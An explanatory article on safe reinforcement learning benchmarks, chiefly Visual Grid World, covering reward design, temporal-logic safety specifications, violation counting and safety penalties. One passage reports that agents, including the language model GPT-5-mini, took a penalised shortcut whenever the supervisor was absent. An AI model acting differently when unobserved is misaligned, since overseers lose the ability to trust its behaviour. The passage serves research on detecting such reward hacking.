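# Evaluating safe reinforcement learning on visual grid worlds: safety rules, rewards and layouts

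## What is a visual grid-world benchmark for safe reinforcement learning?

A visual grid world is a small navigation task on a board of cells. A learning program, called the agent, sees the board only as a picture and moves one cell at a time. It earns reward at target cells and must avoid cells that a safety rule forbids. Researchers use these tasks as benchmarks, or standard tests, to compare how much reward each method earns and how often it breaks the rule, both during and after learning. A typical example is Visual Grid World, which He, León and Belardinelli (2021) used in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* to test a method for blocking an agent's dangerous actions.

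### Observation, action, reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and the next observation. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to learn which actions lead to reward by trying them. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the aim of training as finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

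The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of sets of states and actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. On a grid world, the state is roughly the positions of the agent, the targets and the unsafe cells. If the agent sees only something derived from the state, such as an image, the model becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process, which is how He and colleagues describe their setting.

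One run from a starting position to an end point is an episode. The rewards collected along the way add up to the return, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agents in Visual Grid World train with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Suppose an agent loses 1 point on each of two moves and gains 100 on the third. Its return is −1 − 0.99 + 98.01 = 96.02. The same 100-point gain a hundred steps away would add only about 37 points, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.37. The discount applies only in training, and the published test scores are undiscounted sums of rewards.

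Training depends partly on chance, which affects the neural network's starting weights, the exploratory moves and the positions of the targets. A random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator used for these. Two copies of the same method with different seeds can end up with quite different policies, so researchers train several copies and average their results. He and colleagues trained five. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, measured how the 95% confidence interval around the average score narrows as seeds are added. Its half-width was about 90% of the average at two seeds, 40% at three and 22% at five. Those tasks are not grid worlds and the figures will not carry over exactly, but they are a reason to be wary of small differences between five-seed averages.

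### The rules of Visual Grid World

The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which amounts to 12,288 numbers at three colour values per pixel. The image shows the agent in green, the targets in black and the unsafe cells in red. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. Targets appear at random places, and the board's layout is either fixed or generated by a program.

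Movement in Visual Grid World is deterministic, so an agent that chooses "left" goes left, and every entry into a red cell follows from the action the environment received. Movement in many lava grids is partly random. In the ones that *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, every move has some probability of going in another direction, so safety can only mean avoiding the lava with high enough probability.

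The rewards are as follows.

| What happens at the time step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent reaches a target | 100 |
| The agent enters an unsafe cell | −40 |
| The agent does not move | −10 |
| Anything else | −1 |

An episode lasts 500 steps and continues after the agent enters a red cell or reaches a target, as the scores show. One of the tested agents averaged about 34 violations per episode on the generated layouts, and the best average on the fixed layout was about 15,000 points, which takes roughly 150 targets.

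The table doesn't make clear whether an agent that stands still on a red cell loses 40 points for that step or only 10, because the 40-point penalty is for *entering* an unsafe cell. This ambiguity doesn't affect the count of violations, since the safety rule is about *being* in a red cell at any time before the episode ends.

### What the image adds

In many grid worlds, the agent is given the location of the danger. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a board of 10 by 10 cells, a fifth of them lava. Its agent receives 30 numbers: its own coordinates, the goal's coordinates, a battery level, and 25 values that mark the lava in the 5 by 5 block around it. The agent still has to learn to avoid lava, but it doesn't have to learn what lava looks like.

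In Visual Grid World, the agent has to learn both. An untrained network does not associate red pixels with a penalty and has to learn the link from experience, which at first means entering red cells.

The evaluator can read the true state of the board directly. The labelling function that He and colleagues attach to the simulator marks this state as "safe" or "unsafe" at every time step. The violation count comes from these labels, so an agent that misreads the picture cannot distort it. The count does not show why a violation happened. The agent may have failed to recognise the cell, predicted its own movement badly, or learned a policy in which the violation is worth losing 40 points.

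Tomilin and colleagues trained the same methods once on state readings and once on camera frames, also 64 by 64 pixels. On three navigation tasks, every method earned less reward from the frames and had more trouble staying within its safety limit. On the other five tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from pixels. These tasks used three-dimensional scenes with simulated physics. Flat coloured squares are surely easier to read, so Visual Grid World is a fairly easy test of vision, though the agent still has to work from images.

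### Violations during learning and after it

Safe exploration means keeping safety violations low while the agent is learning and afterward. Trial and error makes this inherently difficult, because an agent cannot predict the effects of its actions until it has learned how its environment works.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend measuring safety over everything the agent does in training, not just over separate test runs. They expect that some problems, especially those involving people, will prove too hard to simulate well and that training will move into the real world, where each violation during learning is a real accident. Looking only at the finished policy could be reasonable if all the training happens in a simulator, where early mistakes do no harm.

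The two measurements can differ greatly, and a table of final scores would not show violations that happened earlier in training. On one of the tasks in *CRAX*, a humanoid robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Every method that Tomilin and colleagues tracked on this task finished within its safety limit, but all but one had exceeded it earlier in training. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports that an image-based agent reached the highest return on its task after spending about 50,000 training steps on grass, the forbidden area.

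Reward is also a poor measure of safety. In a lava grid from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent with no safety filter reached a stable, reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

He and colleagues report three numbers for each method: the average reward per test episode, the average number of violations per test episode, and the total number of violations during training. The two violation figures are not on the same scale, because one is per episode and the other covers a whole training run.

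### Where the design comes from

Researchers tested safe exploration on grid worlds well before agents learned from images. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, used grids whose cells have heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, so it may get stuck in a pit. They call a policy safe at level δ if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its starting point with probability at least δ. This definition doesn't involve forbidden cells.

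One argument against using lists of unsafe states is based on an example in which two policies pass through the same state. One policy is safe at level 0.8, while the other ends in a trap with certainty. Their safety depends on how often the agent takes the risk, which a label on the state can't capture.

Caution also helped exploration on a simulated 2-by-1-kilometre stretch of Mars. The ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater, while an explorer held to a safety level of 0.98 covered more ground. Researchers still use this terrain. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) reports violations on it separately for the exploration phase and the phase after it. One of the two methods tested had one violation during exploration and none afterwards.

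Visual Grid World instead labels individual states as safe or unsafe. This definition is also established, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists it next to Moldovan and Abbeel's. If safety meant being able to return, Visual Grid World would contain no danger, because nothing in the published rules stops an agent from stepping straight back out of a red cell. Ray and colleagues object that the return standard forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Labelled cells avoid that problem and are easy to count, but somebody has to decide in advance which cells are unsafe.

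The other precursor is *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments from DeepMind that illustrate eight safety problems, including safe exploration. The boards are at most 10 by 10 cells, and the agents received them as grids of numbers. The main design idea is to score the agent with both a reward function, which it sees and learns from, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers actually wanted, including safety.

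In the "absent supervisor" grid, for instance, a short cut to the goal crosses a tile that deducts 30 points from the visible reward only if a supervisor is present. The hidden function always deducts the 30 points. Both learning agents that Leike and colleagues tested took the short cut whenever the supervisor was away. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same grids to language models as text, and the pattern persisted. On this grid, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden function.

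The safe-exploration task in the set, "island navigation", is a different sort of problem because its visible and hidden functions are identical. A robot has to reach a goal without touching the surrounding water, and the agent receives its distance to the nearest water at every step. The task tests whether the agent can learn the route without entering the water. Both of the 2017 agents, which had no means of using that distance, learned the route only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

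Visual Grid World poses this problem with an image instead of a grid of numbers. It also keeps safety separate from task success, whereas a performance function combines them into one score. Leike and colleagues point out that with a combined score, an agent that does nothing, and so harms nothing, can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

They favor such tiny boards because the learning problem is simple and few other factors can confuse the result. They call the grids minimal safety checks because an algorithm that behaves unsafely even here is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated real setting, where testing is much harder. They acknowledge that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

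Their agents explored by making random moves, which is an inefficient way to cover a grid, and needed a fair amount of tuning before they maximised the visible reward well. A failure on a small board may therefore reflect poor exploration as much as a missing safety mechanism.

Doing well on one grid is also weak evidence that an agent will do well on another. Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models without training them on the grids. All four came close to the best possible score on island navigation, but each averaged below zero on another grid from the same set, where the agent has to walk around lava instead of water.

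## How is "stay out of the unsafe cells" written in temporal logic?

The safety rule in Visual Grid World applies to a whole episode. Propositional logic can express that the agent is not in a red cell now, but not "never" or "until". Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for these. Computer scientists first used LTL to specify how concurrent programs behave over time, and reinforcement learning researchers now use it to specify tasks and safety rules. A safety rule written in LTL is called a specification.

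### Propositions and labels

The smallest parts of a formula are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each time step. Visual Grid World needs two. The proposition *red* is true when the agent is in an unsafe cell, and *ended* is true only at the end of the episode.

These names mean nothing until something connects them to the board. The labelling function does this by taking a state and returning the set of propositions that are true in it. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a set of event detectors, which trigger when a proposition is present. An episode then becomes a sequence of labels, called a trace. If the agent crosses a red cell on the third of five steps, the trace is

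{ }, { }, {red}, { }, {ended}

Everything else about the episode drops out. Two episodes with the same trace get the same verdict, however differently the agent moved.

The labelling function in He et al. maps each state directly to "safe" or "unsafe", so it identifies what is on the board and applies the safety rule in one step. This somewhat complicates counting violations.

### The operators on a finite episode

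Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, but an episode ends. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, defines a version for finite sequences. It keeps the same formulas but changes what they mean near the end of the sequence.

| Formula | Name | True at step *i* if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | a step *i* + 1 exists and p is true there |
| F p | eventually | p is true at step *i* or at some later step |
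| G p | always | p is true at step *i* and at every later step |
| p U q | until | q is true at step *i* or at some later step, and p is true at every step from *i* until just before that one |

A formula holds for an episode if it is true at the first step. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F ¬p.

The "strong" next, X p, is false at the last step whatever p is, because there is no next step. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) also defines a weak next, ¬X ¬p, which is true at the last step.

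Combinations of operators can change meaning even more. On an endless sequence, GF p ("always eventually p") means that p keeps recurring. On a finite one, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that p is true at the last step. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) give an agent on a slippery 10-by-10 grid the task GF g₁ ∧ GF g₂, which is to keep visiting two kinds of cell. On a finite episode, the agent would have to be in both kinds of cell at the last step, which is impossible if the two kinds don't overlap. Hau and Abate treat the task as endless and count completed rounds.

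### "Always not red" and "not red until the end"

The obvious way to write the rule is

G ¬red

He and colleagues write

¬red U ended

or "the agent is not in a red square until the episode has ended". They chose this form because they restrict themselves to *syntactically co-safe* formulas, which leave out "always".

Co-safety relies on the idea that a finite beginning of an endless sequence is sometimes enough to settle whether a formula holds. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2001) call a finite beginning a bad prefix if every continuation breaks the formula. A formula is a safety formula if every sequence that breaks it has a bad prefix. G ¬red is a safety formula because any beginning that contains a red step is a bad prefix.

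Co-safety is the counterpart of safety. A formula is co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix, which is a finite beginning that guarantees the formula holds whatever comes next. G ¬red is not co-safe, because the next step could still be red after any number of safe steps.

A syntactically co-safe formula follows a grammar that guarantees co-safety. The grammar allows "and", "or", next, until and eventually, but allows "not" only directly in front of an atomic proposition. Without this restriction, "always not red" could be written as ¬F red, even though the grammar excludes "always". The formula ¬red U ended obeys the grammar, and its good prefixes are the beginnings that reach *ended* with no red step before it.

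The benchmark's safety rule, ¬red U ended, is not a safety formula in the technical sense. An endless walk over safe cells violates the rule because *ended* never becomes true, yet no finite part of that walk is a bad prefix. This causes no problem in Visual Grid World, where every episode ends after 500 steps.

He and colleagues say they made this choice because a program can monitor co-safe formulas efficiently by a technique called progression. But this is a weak reason to avoid "always" on a finite episode. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, uses progression on formulas that contain G, so G ¬red would have worked just as well here.

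### Progression by hand

Progression processes the trace one step at a time, rewriting the formula after each step into the condition that the rest of the episode must satisfy.

For "until", the rewriting uses a rule that Kupferman and Vardi give. The formula p U q is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and p U q is true from the next step on. If φ stands for ¬red U ended, what remains after each step is

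ended ∨ (¬red ∧ φ)

with the current truth values of *ended* and *red* filled in. Here are two five-step episodes, one safe and one in which the agent crosses a red cell at step 3.

| Step | Safe episode | What remains | Unsafe episode | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | false ∨ (true ∧ φ) = φ | { } | φ |
| 2 | { } | φ | { } | φ |
| 3 | { } | φ | {red} | false ∨ (false ∧ φ) = false |
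| 4 | { } | φ | { } | false |
| 5 | {ended} | true ∨ (true ∧ φ) = true | {ended} | false |

The program stores only the current formula, not the episode. That formula is always φ, "true" or "false", so the monitor is a machine with three states. Larger formulas need more states, but still finitely many. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the result that every co-safe formula converts into a finite automaton that accepts exactly its good prefixes.

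Bacchiani specifies that the monitor must read the label of the state the agent arrives in, not the one it leaves. Otherwise, the monitor would never check the state reached by the last move.

### The red cell at the last step

Suppose the agent stays safe for four steps and enters a red cell on the fifth, just as the episode ends. The label for that step is {red, ended}, so the formula reduces to true ∨ (false ∧ φ), which is true, and the episode passes.

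This follows from the definition of "until", which requires ¬red only at the steps *before* *ended* becomes true. G ¬red would fail the same episode. If *ended* is true only at the last step, the two formulas disagree only in this case.

In Visual Grid World, the gap covers one step in 500 and can hardly affect the results. It would matter a great deal in a grid where touching lava ends the episode, because *red* and *ended* would become true at the same step. Every episode would then satisfy the formula, even those that end in lava.

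One easy repair is to write ¬red U (ended ∧ ¬red), which is still co-safe and agrees with G ¬red at every step. Another is to make *ended* true one step later, after the final state. De Giacomo and Vardi use a similar marker to turn finite traces into infinite ones. Their proposition Tail is true throughout the original trace and false afterwards, so ¬red U ¬Tail covers the last step too. He et al. write that their proposition is true only "at the end of an episode", which could mean either at the final state or one step after it.

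### One broken formula, many violations

He and colleagues define a violation as having occurred "whenever φ does not hold". In the unsafe episode above, φ turned false at step 3 and stayed false, even after the agent left the red cell. Entering a second red cell would not have changed it. By this definition, an episode can have at most one violation, yet the benchmark reports averages as high as 33.7 per episode. The count must therefore use another definition, which the paper does not give.

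The choice makes a big difference, for example in a 500-step episode where the agent enters a red cell at step 100, leaves after three steps, and crosses another red cell at step 300.

| What counts as one violation | Violations in this episode |
|---|---|
| An episode that breaks the formula | 1 |
| An entry into a red cell | 2 |
| A time step in a red cell | 4 |
| A time step at which the formula is already false | 401 |

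Averages above 1 rule out the first definition. The last is the most literal reading of the paper's wording, but it fits the training totals badly. On the fixed layout, He and colleagues' own agent averaged 1,262 violations over all of training, which starts with five episodes (2,500 steps) of random moves. If the total includes those episodes, that definition would require the agent to avoid every red cell for about half of the random steps and then make no mistakes in the rest of training.

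The paper most plausibly counts one violation for each time step the agent spends in a red cell, because its labelling function labels each state separately. The published number would then measure how often the plain statement "not red" is false, rather than measuring the temporal formula. It would also depend on how long the agent stays in a red cell, so ten steps on one cell would count as ten violations, while a count of entries would give one.

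Other benchmarks count violations differently. Hau and Abate stop a training episode as soon as the agent can no longer satisfy its formula, so an episode can contain at most one violation. Their standard agent averaged 21.51 violations over 40 training episodes, so about half of its episodes failed. A more cautious version, which checks one step ahead for danger, averaged 18.67. Neither total is comparable with the 33.7 violations per episode in Visual Grid World.

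### Rules that include a goal

Replacing *ended* with a goal gives a reach-avoid formula:

¬unsafe U goal

This formula requires the agent to reach the goal and stay safe on the way. An agent that stands still in a safe cell for 500 steps satisfies the Visual Grid World formula but not this one.

Reach-avoid formulas can also nest. In *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, a robot has to collect an orange flag (o) and a blue flag (b) in either order without first collecting a yellow one (y):

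¬y U ((o ∧ (¬y U b)) ∨ (b ∧ (¬y U o)))

All of these rules no longer apply once the agent reaches the goal, which makes sense if the episode ends there. But in Visual Grid World, the best agents reach about 150 targets in 500 steps, so for them "not red until target" would stop applying after three or four steps.

The designer can keep the ban in force by separating the two parts. Bacchiani uses F goal ∧ G ¬hole for FrozenLake, a standard grid of ice with holes in it. The full formula has a third clause, G (act → F reset), which means that whenever "act" happens, "reset" must happen at that step or later. An agent can also satisfy this clause vacuously, by never triggering "act".

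### Safety over the next few steps

Some methods only look a short way ahead. He and colleagues call a stretch of at most H states *H-bounded safe* if the labelling function marks every state in it as safe. For three states, the formula would be

¬red ∧ X ¬red ∧ XX ¬red

This formula is co-safe because it contains no "always". Under the strong next, however, it is false at the last two steps of every episode, because it refers to steps that don't exist. The weak next avoids this problem. He and colleagues instead let the stretch stop early at a terminal state.

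They set H to 2 in Visual Grid World. This short horizon is enough because the agent can always stay where it is, so as long as the red cells don't move, an agent in a safe cell has at least one safe action. In their other benchmark, Cliff Driver, a car has to stop before the edge of a cliff, and they set H to 6. If a crash becomes unavoidable more than H steps before it happens, a check over H steps will not catch the mistake in time.

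Their definition for policies is more lenient than it may sound. In every state where a safe stretch exists, the policy must choose an action that begins at least one safe stretch. This is enough when movement is deterministic, because the agent can continue along that stretch. On ice, a single lucky path past the lava would satisfy the definition even if most attempts ended in the lava.

### Slippery grids and probabilities

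On a slippery grid, the designer has to specify how much risk of entering the lava is acceptable. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does this with probabilistic computation tree logic, a temporal logic that can refer to the probability of an event. Its query for a grid with slippery tiles is

Pmin=? [ F "AgentLava" ]

The answer is the lowest probability of ever reaching lava that any policy can achieve. Replacing F with F<=15 limits the question to the next 15 steps.

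A program can calculate the risk of a single action from these probabilities. It finds the minimum probability of reaching lava from each state the action might lead to, then averages these minimums, weighting each by how likely the action is to lead to that state. The action counts as safe if its risk does not exceed a threshold. The experiments on this grid used a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, to enforce thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001.

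As a simplified example of what the thresholds do, suppose each move on the ice has a 0.1 probability of pushing the agent one row towards the lava, and an agent that doesn't slip reaches firm ground. The risk of reaching the lava is then 0.1 from the row next to it, 0.01 from the second row, where the agent would have to slip twice, and 0.001 from the third. A threshold of 0.01 therefore keeps the agent out of the nearest row, and a threshold of 0.001 keeps it out of the nearest two.

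The threshold limits the risk of each action, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, which a learning agent may well not do. If it took 100 actions that each had a 1% chance of putting it in the lava, its total chance of ending up there would be about 63%.

### A rule that depends on history

In all the grids so far, a cell is either unsafe or not. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested a different sort of rule on a 9-by-9 grid with walls and four bombs. A robot has to visit coloured regions in a given order, and it must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. With *b* for "on a bomb", one way to write this is

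G ¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb)

In other words, the robot never spends three steps in a row on bombs. No list of unsafe cells can express this rule. A robot that has just arrived on a bomb may stay for another step, but one that has already been there for two steps may not, even though the board looks the same in both cases.

Progression shows how much memory the rule needs. Call the formula B.

| Latest steps | What remains |
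|---|---|
| Not on a bomb | B |
| One step on a bomb | ¬(b ∧ Xb) ∧ B |
| Two steps on a bomb | ¬b ∧ B |
| Three steps on a bomb | false |

So the monitor needs one state each for zero, one and two consecutive bomb steps, plus an error state. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a rule of the form "every state must have a certain label" needs only one state and an error state.

The extra memory adds few situations on a board this small. Leaving aside walls and the order of the regions, there are 81 positions. Each of the four bomb cells now counts twice, once for the first step there and once for the second, which makes 85 situations. The agent also needs access to this memory. One picture of the board doesn't show how long the robot has been standing on a bomb, so an agent that reacted only to the current picture could not tell when it had to move. He and colleagues' labelling function receives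 only the current state, so it would have the same problem unless the designer added the step count to the state.

The bomb rule is also a good example of how the end of an episode can change a formula. "If the robot is on a bomb, it is off the bomb one or two steps later" looks like the same rule:

G (b → (X ¬b ∨ XX ¬b))

The two formulas are equivalent on infinite sequences. On a finite episode, a robot that first touches a bomb at the last step satisfies the first formula but violates the second, because both uses of the strong next are false at that step.

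### What the formula leaves to the designer

Someone has to choose the propositions, write the formula and supply the labels. In Visual Grid World the simulator supplies exact labels, as is common. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) notes that much of the literature assumes that the specification is given and its propositions are observable, either perfectly or with some noise. *Do It for HER* (2026) objects that researchers usually treat the labelling function as a black box, which can lead to errors and makes the formulas harder to interpret.

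Even a simple rule can be written incorrectly. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) uses a relative of LTL for a grid with a red square to avoid. Its formula requires ¬x_is1 ∧ ¬y_is2 at every step. If these names refer to column 1 and row 2, the formula bans the whole column and the whole row. To ban only the cell where they cross, it would need ∨ in place of ∧.

Tools can automate part of the work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates the formal model of a grid from the program that defines the grid, so the two match by construction. In other environments, the user has to write a function that maps the agent's observations to the model's states, and a mistake in that function would apply the safety check to the wrong state. In both cases, the user chooses the safety property and the acceptable risk.

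Outside a simulator, labels have to come from sensors or trained classifiers, which make mistakes. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 12-by-9 grid in which two of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is 99% accurate, both when there is a machine and when there isn't. But when it fires, there is only about a 65% chance that the agent is at a coffee machine, because almost all cells have no machine. In 10,800 readings spread evenly over the grid, the sensor would fire correctly 198 times and wrongly 106 times.

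Errors at this rate would make a safety monitor very unreliable. In a perfectly safe episode of 500 steps, a red-cell detector with the same accuracy would report about five violations, while the best learned policy in Visual Grid World averages 0.30 per episode on the fixed layout. The formula would be affected even more than the count, because a single false alarm makes it permanently false. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through 500 steps without one is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the monitor would wrongly mark more than 99% of safe episodes as unsafe. Parac and colleagues avoid yes-or-no verdicts by having their agent work with the probability of each proposition.

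Missed detections are less frequent in this example but more dangerous. The detector would miss any given red step 1% of the time, but a detector that consistently failed to recognise one kind of unsafe cell would miss every violation on cells of that kind.

Errors can also feed back into learning if the agent learns the labels itself. He and colleagues propose an agent that trains a neural network to predict which states are unsafe, and its shield relies on those predictions. They note that if the network starts out labelling every state as unsafe, the shield can keep the agent from exploring, so the agent doesn't collect the experience that would correct the labels. They therefore begin training with the shield switched off and accept some early violations.

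## Is a penalty for unsafe cells the same as a rule against them?

A safety rule forbids the agent to enter unsafe cells, while a penalty only subtracts from its reward when it enters one. An agent that maximises reward will still enter an unsafe cell whenever it gains more than the penalty by doing so. The penalty therefore leads to the same behaviour as the rule only if it outweighs anything the agent could gain by breaking the rule, and in some environments no penalty is large enough.

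### A choice that no penalty gets right

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give a small example. The designer wants an agent to have the best possible chance of reaching a goal without ever being in a bad state. The agent chooses between two actions:

- Action a₁ leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal.
- Action a₂ leads through a safe state to the goal with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the agent slips into a different bad state and stays there forever.

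Since a₁ always breaks the rule and a₂ breaks it only with probability p, a₂ is the right choice for any p below 1.

Now suppose the agent learns from rewards instead. It gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses r points for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. The goal is two steps away, so it is worth 0.8² = 0.64. The bad state on the way costs 0.8r, which gives

value of a₁ = 0.64 − 0.8r

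If the agent slips after choosing a₂, it loses r at every step from then on, and 0.8r + 0.64r + … adds up to 4r. So

value of a₂ = 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

The agent prefers a₂ if r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p. With p = 0.1, any penalty r above 0.16 produces the intended choice. With p = 0.3, the condition is −0.4r > 0.192, which no positive r satisfies. Raising the penalty then strengthens the preference for a₁, because a₂ leads to more expected discounted time in bad states (1.2 steps against 0.8).

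In this example, penalties stop working once the slip probability p reaches 1 − γ, which is 0.2. With the discount factor of 0.99 from Visual Grid World, they would stop working at a slip probability of 1%.

The reward-maximising agent is acting sensibly given its penalty. The penalty measures how long the agent spends in bad states, whereas a single visit breaks the rule. A count of red time steps differs in the same way from a count of episodes that break the formula. If the bad state were a room with radiation, a designer might well prefer one certain, brief visit to a 30% chance of staying forever.

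A designer who wants the rule needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has been in a bad state yet. The agent then receives the penalty only the first time. This reduces the total penalty for a slip from 4r to 0.8r, and a₂ is better whenever r > 0.8p/(1 − p). At p = 0.3, this threshold is about 0.34.

This threshold still depends on p. The designer can avoid choosing a number by using the bit to withhold the goal reward after any visit to a bad state. Then a₁ has value 0 and a₂ has value 0.64(1 − p), so a₂ is better for every p below 1. The formula that Littman and colleagues use has this effect, because visiting a single bad state fails the whole task.

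As with the bomb rule, the agent's policy needs access to this memory as well, because a picture of the board doesn't show it.

### Why not maximise the chance of satisfying the formula?

An agent could drop rewards and maximise the probability that its formula holds, but Littman and colleagues show that it sometimes cannot learn to do this in finite time.

Suppose an agent has to stay in a good state forever and can choose between two actions. The first keeps it there with probability 1 at each step, so it satisfies the formula with certainty. The second keeps it there with probability 0.999999, so the agent is sure to leave eventually and the action satisfies the formula with probability 0. The agent has to tell the two apart, but if it tried the second action 10,000 times, it would have about a 99% chance of seeing no exit. However many trials it makes, the difference could be too small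 for it to detect.

Their solution is a version of LTL in which each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Always" then applies for a random but finite number of steps. If the chance of expiry is one in ten, the two actions satisfy the rule with probabilities of 1 and about 0.99999, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters.

A fixed episode length has much the same effect. The imperfect action would succeed with probability 0.9995 over the 500 steps of a Visual Grid World episode. This objection to temporal logic therefore applies to endless tasks but matters little for the benchmark.

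### What the rewards in Visual Grid World favour

Visual Grid World also avoids the trap in the two-action example, because movement is deterministic and the agent can step out of a red cell. The remaining question is whether a 40-point penalty is large enough to keep the agent out of red cells. He et al. do not calculate this, so the figures below are rough estimates from their published averages.

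Their best learned agent on the fixed layout earned 15,067 points in 500 steps, or about 30 per step. Suppose going around a red cell takes two extra steps. The agent loses 1 point on each and misses about 60 points it could have earned in that time, so the detour lowers its score by about 62. It loses 40 points for crossing the red cell instead of the usual 1, a difference of 39, so crossing is better by about 23 points.

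On the generated layouts, the best learned agent earned 8,084 points, or about 16 per step, which makes time less valuable.

| Layout | Average reward per step | Cost of a two-step detour | Cost of a four-step detour | Extra cost of crossing one red cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30 | 62 | 125 | 39 |
| Generated | 16 | 34 | 69 | 39 |

On the generated layouts, a two-step detour yields a higher return than crossing a single red cell, but a four-step detour yields a lower one. Any two routes between the same cells of a grid differ by an even number of moves, so the shortest detour adds two steps. On the fixed layout, even that detour yields a lower return under the published reward than crossing a single red cell.

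Discounting at 0.99 barely changes these figures. More serious limitations are that the estimate uses the average reward as the value of saved time and doesn't measure how often a red cell lies on a shortcut.

A fixed penalty of 40 points can deter an agent early in training but fail to deter it later, when it has learned to collect targets quickly. A two-step detour around an unsafe cell is worthwhile only while the agent earns less than 18.5 points per step, or about 9,250 per episode. A beginner earning 5 points per step loses 12 points by going around, which is well below the penalty.

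However, He and colleagues did not train their proposed agent on exactly these rewards. They replaced the reward with a punishment whenever a violation occurred or the shield overrode an action. They say only that this punishment is negative, so it could be milder than the −40 it replaces (−5, for example). It would have to be below about −63 to make a two-step detour worthwhile on the fixed layout.

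This agent averaged only 0.30 violations per test episode on the fixed layout. That could be because the penalty was large, the shield prevented most violations, or the layout offers few useful shortcuts through red cells. The published numbers are consistent with all three explanations.

### The smallest penalty that works

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe whatever the other rewards are. They call it the Minmax penalty. In their setting, every episode ends at a goal or in an unsafe state, and there is no discounting. A policy is safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. Their formula for the size of the penalty is

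(R_max − R_min) × D / C

or the size of the worst ordinary reward, if that is larger. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 if movement is deterministic and approaches 0 as chance takes over.

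An agent can gain at most R_max − R_min per step, for about D steps, by choosing a less safe policy. If its choices change the risk only slightly, the penalty has to be larger to outweigh that gain.

In the simplest example, each step costs 1 point, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. Walking to the goal costs 2 points. With a penalty of 1, the agent does better by going straight into the unsafe state and ending the episode. The penalty has to exceed 2 for the goal to be the better choice, and the formula gives the same threshold, (0 + 1) × 2 / 1 = 2.

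The formula can give a larger penalty than necessary when movement is random. If each of the agent's two actions has a 25% chance of having the other's effect, and the final step to the goal has a 25% chance of failing, C drops to 0.5 and the formula gives 4. Comparing the two actions directly shows that any penalty above about 2.3 is enough. The 2023 version of *ROSARL* presented the formula as an exact threshold. In a 2024 version, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues use D and C only to bound the penalty and report that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means no known method does so efficiently in all cases.

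### Learning the penalty during training

The agent can't easily measure D and C, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues base the penalty on the agent's value predictions instead. Many learning agents already predict each state's value, meaning the return they expect from it. The algorithm records the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted so far and uses the difference as the penalty. If the highest is 0.8 and the lowest is −0.6, the penalty for entering an unsafe state is 1.4. The algorithm does not estimate C, but accidents lower the predictions, so the penalty tends to grow where movement is less reliable.

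Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, keep this rule. It is practical because it works with any base learning algorithm and adds no new settings to tune.

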